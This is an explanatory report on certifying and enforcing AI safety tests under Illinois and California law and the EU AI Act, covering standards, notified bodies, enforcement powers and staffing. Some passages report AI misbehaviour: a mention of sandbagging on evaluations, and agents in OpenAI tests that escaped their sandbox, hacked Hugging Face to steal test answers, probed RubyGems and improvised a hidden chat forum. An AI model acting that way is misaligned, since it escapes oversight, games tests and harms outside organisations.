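# Certifying and enforcing AI safety tests: why regimes take years to build even when few firms are covered

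## What certifying and enforcing AI safety tests involves

In AI safety certification, an assessor examines an AI model, or the company behind it, against a stated standard and formally states the result so that others can rely on it. Enforcement is what a public authority does when a company skips the examination, fails it or lies about it. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, often because of a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States began requiring drugs to be approved before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The arrangements for AI are new and mostly unfinished. They concern developers, the companies that train a model or build an AI system and must answer for its safety. The strictest recent American laws target developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models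 of their time.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of companies training frontier models in the United States at only five to ten. Yet lawmakers who want these companies audited allow a long time before the first audit. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, but those audits begin only in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A California bill would have started independent audits in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. Most of the time goes into setting up what must exist before an assessor can begin, since auditing so few firms can hardly explain the wait.

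### The seven links

A working regime needs seven things, in roughly this order.

1. The law has to say who is covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the state Senate passed, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, later fine-tuning included. The audit duty falls only on developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

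2. Someone has to decide what is safe enough. The Illinois text describes the harm it is meant to prevent, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but leaves each developer to set the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. Nor can an auditor borrow a standard from elsewhere: Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted set of audit criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

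3. Testers need a method that turns the standard into something they can measure. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, described how METR, a nonprofit that tests models, checked whether a model could copy itself and operate without human control. Staff gave the model every advantage they could, including the best prompts, useful tools and extra training. If it still came nowhere near succeeding, they could be fairly confident that the ordinary version was safe in this respect. METR's policy director said then that "the evals are not ready". Testing has become more rigorous since, but a model may have seen the test questions in training, or may underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging.

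4. There has to be a competent assessor. Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. The Senate's text gives no public office the job of approving auditors, so the developer makes the first judgement of who qualifies.

5. The assessor needs access to the model and the records. At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues. A serious audit may need the model's internal parameters, a version without its safeguards (to see the worst case), incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff.

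6. Somebody has to reach a decision, and the developer needs a way to contest it. An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The Senate's text contains no appeal against that finding.

7. Failure has to cost something. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can pursue them, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* sets out. For a company just over the revenue line, the largest first fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

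An invented case shows how a country can have six of the seven links and still be unable to enforce anything. The country has six frontier developers and bans the sale of any model that gives an amateur "substantial" help in making a dangerous virus. The law names the six companies, sets a heavy fine, opens their models and records to inspection, creates an appeals tribunal and pays for a laboratory staffed by good biologists, but nobody has defined "substantial". The laboratory runs a trial in which amateurs with a search engine get 31 per cent of a planning exercise right and amateurs with the model get 38 per cent. It fails the model, and the developer appeals. The tribunal has no threshold for judging the seven-point difference, so it overturns the finding and the fine. The other five companies then have no reason to accept a fail either.

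The European Union has run into this problem with its rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The EU uses "high-risk" for AI that is used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay tied to the technical standards and the bodies that would assess products against them, neither of which was in place (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The final amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

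Most of the seven parts, including the definition, standard, test method and appeals procedure, take about as much work for six companies as for six hundred. Only the assessors' workload clearly grows with the number of firms.

### Who does the checking

Under self-assessment, the developer tests its own model and publishes or files the result. This is quick, and the developer knows the model best, but it leaves the judgement with a company that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, as a warning about too much self-certification. California relies largely on self-assessment. According to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), the state's large developers must publish a safety framework stating how they test for and limit catastrophic risks.

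Illinois has chosen to have developers hire their own auditors. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Those rules prevent the most blatant abuses, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues blame the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard partly on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. The small number of AI companies makes the regime harder to build, because a specialist auditor would depend heavily on each client. A firm that audited six frontier developers for equal fees, and had no other business, would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each.

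A private verifier licensed by the state answers to a public authority as well as to its client. The authority decides which firms may do the work, inspects what they do and can take away their licences, even if the developer still pays the bill. The EU's notified bodies, which member states designate to certify products, are one example. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for frontier AI, with an oversight body modelled on the US board that has overseen company auditors since the Enron scandal. The body's standards would need government approval, but it would sit outside government so that it could pay enough to compete for staff.

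In government testing, public employees examine the model. The British and American AI institutes have tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Government testers have no client to please, though developers take part voluntarily and could stop. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the work, and they also dislike giving one institution so much power over AI oversight. Many contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI or might audit it, so its preference for private auditors deserves some caution, although the hiring problem is real.

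### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a model applies to one version, with one set of safeguards. Companies change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change.

A certificate for a company's procedures covers how the company tests, guards and releases its models. Procedures change slowly enough that a yearly review makes sense, and the review can include models that the company uses only internally. But a company can pass by faithfully following a lax procedure. Illinois audits are of this type. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the Act's duties, including the duty to follow a framework the developer wrote, so a clean report would not mean that anyone had found a particular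 model safe.

Accreditation, the usual name for certifying an auditor, establishes that the auditor is competent and independent enough to do the work, but it provides no evidence about any developer.

Certificates also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor trusts much of what the company reports. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, so no auditor could yet meet a law that required either one.

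### What makes the process fair

A fair process applies the same standard to every developer, uses an independent assessor, costs no more than a small developer can afford, protects trade secrets and gives a right of appeal. Regimes rarely meet all five criteria, partly because the criteria conflict with one another.

California's legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening small startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and later raised it to $500 million. The exemption spares small firms the cost of complying, but it also means that companies no longer all meet the same standard, so a small company with a dangerous model is exempt from duties that a large company with a harmless model must meet.

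Letting each developer write its own thresholds also weakens the common standard, since two companies can pass the same audit while tolerating different amounts of risk. Most outside assessments of AI have run on confidential terms negotiated case by case, which weakens that standard further by letting a developer influence the timing, the scope and what the public can read. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

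Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a leaked model could be copied or misused. Legislation from the Illinois General Assembly would let them require auditors to work on company premises, restrict auditors' note-taking and redact the published report. Outsiders would then have to trust an audit opinion even though they may not see the reasons for it. Secure computing environments could let auditors run tests without taking anything away. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

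Under the appeals process Brundage and colleagues propose, a developer could correct factual errors in a draft report and respond to preliminary findings, with its objections on the record. Remaining disputes would go to arbitration, on terms that keep the developer from stalling the audit. An auditor could also draw an unfavourable conclusion if a developer refused access without good reason.

### How many firms a rule catches

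Lawmakers determine how many firms are covered when they choose what triggers the duty. The usual trigger for frontier models is computing power, and a fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 2 public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 and about 30 above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU presumes a "systemic risk" and adds duties. They projected total spending on AI computing, divided it among model sizes as in past years, and forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecast. These are worldwide counts of models, and one company may train several, so the number of firms grows more slowly.

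Computing power is also a poor guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold. They would cover companies instead of models, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. The revenue thresholds in California and Illinois partly follow this approach, and they keep the number of covered companies small even as more models cross the compute threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California also reviews its definitions annually.

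The EU's wider category of general-purpose models, those usable for many tasks, starts at only 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That threshold covers dozens of companies. The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 of them in August 2026, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) suggests a similar scale, as it found 39 of the training-data summaries that developers must publish and estimated that 20 models lacked one.

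High-risk systems are far more numerous because software is classified by what it does, regardless of computing power. A ten-person company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants can fall under the high-risk rules without having trained a large model.

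## The European Union's certification of high-risk AI systems

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and modelled the rules for high-risk systems on those it already used for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators write broad requirements, private standards bodies work out the technical details, and developers show that their systems comply before selling them. In July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply, an amending regulation came into force and postponed them.

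### From national authority to certificate

Each of the 27 member states must first name a notifying authority, which vets organisations that want to become notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority, which polices systems already on sale. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries apply the Act, Cyprus gave both jobs to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland split market surveillance among 15 existing bodies.

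An organisation that wants to certify AI systems applies to the notifying authority. Under Article 31 of the Act, it must be independent of the developers it assesses, may not design their systems or advise on them, and must have enough permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI. The authority then designates it as a notified body for particular kinds of system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment, lists the codes for these designations. Eleven codes cover AI in regulated products, three cover biometric systems, and a further set covers the underlying technology, such as expert systems. A notified body with a code for medical devices cannot use it to certify face recognition.

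CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards, work out what the AI Act's requirements mean in practice. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has members from more than 20 countries, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs all take part and must agree on the text.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a newly published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has no special legal force until then. Once listed, it counts as a harmonised standard, and a developer that follows it can presume that its system meets the matching legal requirements. Developers don't have to use the standards, but one that shows compliance another way must work out for itself what the law requires, and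 the authorities may disagree.

The last step is the assessment. A developer that assesses itself checks its quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity. If a notified body does the assessment instead, it audits the quality management system and reads the documentation. It can also inspect training and test data, demand more tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. Its certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for other systems. The Act requires a public office to approve the assessors and lets developers appeal against their decisions, two matters that Illinois left open.

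A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower. They may also file their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The July amendment extended both concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm.

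### Which systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems do not need to be assessed by a notified body. The AI Act lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and justice. In all of them except biometrics, developers assess their own systems, so a ten-person company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants would not need a notified body.

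Biometric systems include remote identification, emotion recognition and software that sorts people into categories by their physical traits. Developers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", technical rules the Commission can write when suitable standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system, or a market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

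AI in regulated products goes through the product's own assessment procedure. The AI counts as high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and if one of eleven EU product laws requires an outside assessment of the product. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

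| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other listed areas except biometrics | The developer |
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Regulated product whose law always requires an outside assessor | A notified body |
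| Regulated product whose law allows self-assessment through standards | The developer, if it also applies standards or specifications for all the AI requirements; otherwise a notified body |

Missing standards therefore create more work for notified bodies. A company that sells emotion-recognition software could normally apply the standards and assess itself, but if there are no standards or common specifications, it must have a notified body do the assessment.

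This shortage also affects developers of general-purpose models. When a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the July amendment requires the office to delegate the work to notified bodies.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and the Commission revised its request in June 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the committee's own slides give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC did not deliver the full set by either date.

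In September 2025, the committee's secretariat told national officials that progress was slow because the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many interests took time, and many experts who had never drafted a standard had joined the work. The secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even if every standard had met that forecast, developers would have received them at about the time they had to comply, or later, and the Commission would still have had to review them.

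In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that won enough support in public consultation could also skip the formal vote that usually follows. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

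If a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with the consultation comments in the next version, so developers may use a faulty version before the faults critics found are fixed. CEN and CENELEC point out that the committee's working groups still see each draft and that the consultation stays open to everyone. Concern about openness has persisted, however, and in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission on the issue, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

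So far the committee has finished one of the main standards, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, although Parliament's research service dates it to October. At that point the other harmonised standards were still in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision.

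EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company governs, documents and controls its AI systems over their lifetime. A company could follow all of it and still have no agreed way to measure the accuracy of its computer vision software or judge whether its defences against attack are good enough. An assessor needs other standards to check accuracy and security, and those are unfinished.

The public consultation on EN 18286 was due to open within weeks of the October 2025 decision, so the standard took about nine months from consultation to publication. At the same pace, a draft that went out for consultation in January 2027 would be published around October 2027, two months before the first of the new deadlines. The Commission would still have to review it.

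### Late authorities and late guidance

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted 9 of the 27 that had named both. Another 12 had named one or had a proposal under way, and 6, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither. Some of the largest countries were late. Germany's cabinet adopted a draft law in February 2026, but parliament had not yet passed it, and France also had only a legislative proposal. Italy was the first member state to pass its law, in autumn 2025.

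All 27 member states had completed the simpler task of identifying the public bodies that protect fundamental rights and may request documents about high-risk systems. Much of that work consisted of listing existing institutions. A notifying authority, by contrast, needs a legal mandate, staff and a procedure for judging applicants. Until a country has such an authority, organisations there that want to become notified bodies have nowhere to apply.

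Guidance from the Commission could have filled some of the gap left by the standards, but it was late too. Legislators acknowledged this in the July amendment, which set new deadlines for parts of the guidance. Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. A list of planned guidelines on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, includes one on the competences of assessors and how authorities should designate them. The Act's chapter on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, so authorities that were ready on time had to begin without that guidance.

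### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The amendment delayed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Measured from the Act's adoption, the set-up time rose from about 26 months to almost 42 for the listed areas, and from about 38 to almost 50 for products.

Legislators used the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, to explain why they changed the date on which the duties apply. In recital 40, they blamed the late arrival of standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities. They wrote that these delays "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and could raise costs so much that keeping the original date was no longer justified. In recital 2, they added that late standards and late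 national frameworks had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates over the Commission's proposal to tie the dates to the standards, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent a slow standards committee from delaying the law indefinitely. However, the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards don't exist by then, unless legislators amend the Act again.

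For some systems the delay may become a permanent exemption. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties began, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches an equivalent tool the next day must comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The postponement gives developers 12 to 16 more months to qualify for the exemption, though software that changes often will probably lose it sooner than a stable product.

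The amendment is also meant to make assessors available sooner. Where a product law provides for it, an organisation can submit one application for designation under both that law and the AI Act. An organisation designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act and can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

As a stopgap, notified bodies that already certify regulated products may assess the AI in them, provided an authority has checked their independence and competence. According to Recital 18, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. That deadline falls about six months before the duties for products begin, so the stopgap mainly helps manufacturers who want their assessment early.

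### The assessors' warning

In October 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would jeopardise enforcement, "massively hinder" the application of the Act and delay new products. Team-NB also worried about cost, because the Act obliges notified bodies to employ specialists and overly detailed qualification rules would force them to hire many more. It expected unclear rules to add to the workload, because developers would send in incomplete applications that need several rounds of review.

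The association wanted authorities to build on existing designations, since its members already certify medical products that contain AI. The single application and the reuse of documents meet much of that request. The association also asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs.

In a later statement on the amendment, Team-NB argued that one extra year for medical devices would probably not be enough. Designation can begin only after the EU and national governments have adopted the implementing rules, which Team-NB thought might happen in early 2027 if legislators moved quickly. That would leave roughly 18 months for authorities to designate the notified bodies and for those bodies then to assess the devices. If designation took a year, the notified bodies would have about six months to assess all the AI medical devices that needed a certificate by August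 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the end of the period and warns that the Act could fail for medical devices. It adds that late standards will make each assessment more complicated.

Team-NB's members would gain from easier designation and from compensation, so the association has reason to describe the alternative as a disaster. Its claim about timing is more credible because other sources support it. The Future of Life Institute's count shows how few countries had named both authorities by mid-2026, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also found some member states behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessors. Team-NB's members have also been through designation under the EU's medical device rules, so they know from experience how long it takes. If Team-NB is right about when designation can start, the EU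 will enter 2027 with no notified body fully designated to assess AI in medical devices.

### Missing infrastructure or relief for industry

One explanation for the postponement is that the EU had not built what the law needed. The timing supports this, because CEN and CENELEC had already missed the April 2025 deadline, and many governments had missed the August one, when the Commission first proposed a delay in November 2025.

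The choice of which duties to postpone, and the addition of a new ban, also suggests that legislators were not simply trying to please the industry. From August 2026, companies still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Developers whose systems generate images, audio or text got only four extra months to mark the output as artificial, and only for systems already on the market. Neither duty requires a notified body. The new ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

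The other explanation is that the delay gave companies relief they wanted. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reported that the proposal belonged to a wider package for cutting administrative and compliance burdens on business. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the aim as making compliance easier and the EU more competitive in technology. Banks welcomed the delay, although they can assess their own credit-scoring systems without waiting for a notified body.

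The case for several of the amendment's permanent changes would also have been the same if the standards had been ready in 2025. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will count as containing high-risk AI. They moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the product law for machinery, which will have to include equivalent AI requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support that knowledge.

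The changes did not give companies everything they might have wanted, however. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and so had good reason to welcome real relief. But Raposo found the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had mainly gained time for itself.

How well each explanation fits depends on the type of system. A manufacturer whose device needs a notified body cannot legally sell it until one is available, so the missing infrastructure was a hard limit for these products. The developer of a hiring tool could have complied in August 2026, because it assesses itself and the standards are optional, but at greater expense and with less certainty that an authority would accept its reading of the law. The postponement spared such developers the added expense and uncertainty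 caused by the EU's own delays. Most of the listed areas are in this second position, and the listed areas received a 16-month extension, compared with 12 months for the regulated products that depend most on notified bodies.

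## The EU AI Office and the developers of general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models directly. These developers do not need a notified body, so no member state has to name an authority first and no assessor has to apply for designation. The July 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules did not change their duties or dates. Lawfare points to another advantage over the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which relies on 27 national authorities, some of which critics have called under-resourced and inconsistent.

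Under this arrangement, nobody certifies a general-purpose model before its release. The developer judges its own compliance, and the AI Office decides afterwards whether to check.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

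The wait for harmonised standards has delayed the high-risk rules, but developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

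### From information request to fine

The office would normally start with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. It can demand technical documentation, training-data summaries and the developer's reports on its models. The Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

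If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (its internal parameters), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try. In 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access.

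The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must first consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically rule them out. Banning everyone with a recent contract could leave very few candidates. Lawfare describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the office's own staff. The developer can object to an expert's independence or competence.

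Under Article 93 the Commission can then require a developer to comply with a duty, to reduce a particular risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Companies settle many EU competition cases in a similar way, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

As under the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare estimates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can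 see almost the whole file unredacted, provided they do not pass the contents on to their client.

In an emergency, when a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping the model off the market, and they require only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

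### A year of duties without powers

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began, according to WSGR Data Advisor. During the first year the office could ask companies for information and access to their models, but could not compel them to provide either.

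The Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel during this period, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel did not exist for ten of the twelve months it was meant to cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reports that the procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers they govern took effect.

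The AI Office's inability to compel developers mattered most when it sought access to their models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had obtained access after a three-month wait.

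The office still received information from developers during the year and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces risks. OpenAI also reported a serious incident to the office in July 2026, when the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to report.

### How many people do the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to the Commission official who spoke to Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. The Next Web put the safety team at 36. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told Parliament the team had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

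The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. Soares notes that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the office as already expanding by that number.

The compliance and safety teams have 72 people between them, fewer than two and a half for each of the more than 30 companies that have received formal requests from the Commission. If the office concentrated on the most dangerous models and ten developers needed close supervision, the safety team would have almost four people for each developer. Commission guidance names four main systemic risks (biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation), so each developer would get about one person per risk. That person would have to read the documents, design or commission tests and keep up with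 every new version of the model.

The office also enforces the rules for AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants the office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

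The NGO Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Even if all 38 proposed posts went to the compliance and safety teams, they would have 110 people, 50 fewer than the recommended minimum. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement, so its estimate is likely to be high.

Hiring would not settle how to test the models. At its meeting on 23 November 2026, the Scientific Panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, biological and similar risks, and loss of control. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission also asked outside experts for advice on evaluating models with systemic risk. The Commission can therefore demand a model's weights before its advisers have agreed on how to test it.

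### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, less than a month before the Commission gained its powers, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities. Two of the models, including its flagship Sol, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the hidden answers to the test. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

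The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert panel set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the OpenAI case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents.

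Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". That was true of Parliament and the public, but the AI Office had a report from OpenAI. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the office of their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Benifei's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the Act's design, because a confidential report to one office doesn't warn other companies or let Parliament judge the response.

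The office also depends on companies to decide what counts as serious. The Act requires them to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the threshold is not entirely clear. In another case, independent security researchers found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not reported the case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. It had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

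Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face breach, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Herbosch sits on the Commission's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the office's reach. If they are right, the office can act against a dangerous model once it is on sale but not against a badly contained test of it before then. Virkkunen takes the opposite view, and on 9 October called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). At least one duty clearly starts before release, since developers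 must notify the Commission while a model is still in development. But this is much narrower than a duty to contain the model during tests. Nobody has yet had to defend either reading of the Act in a formal case.

### What the office has enforced so far

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers that the office supervises. It is consistent with Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv, published two days later, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give 1 September, but according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), that was when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

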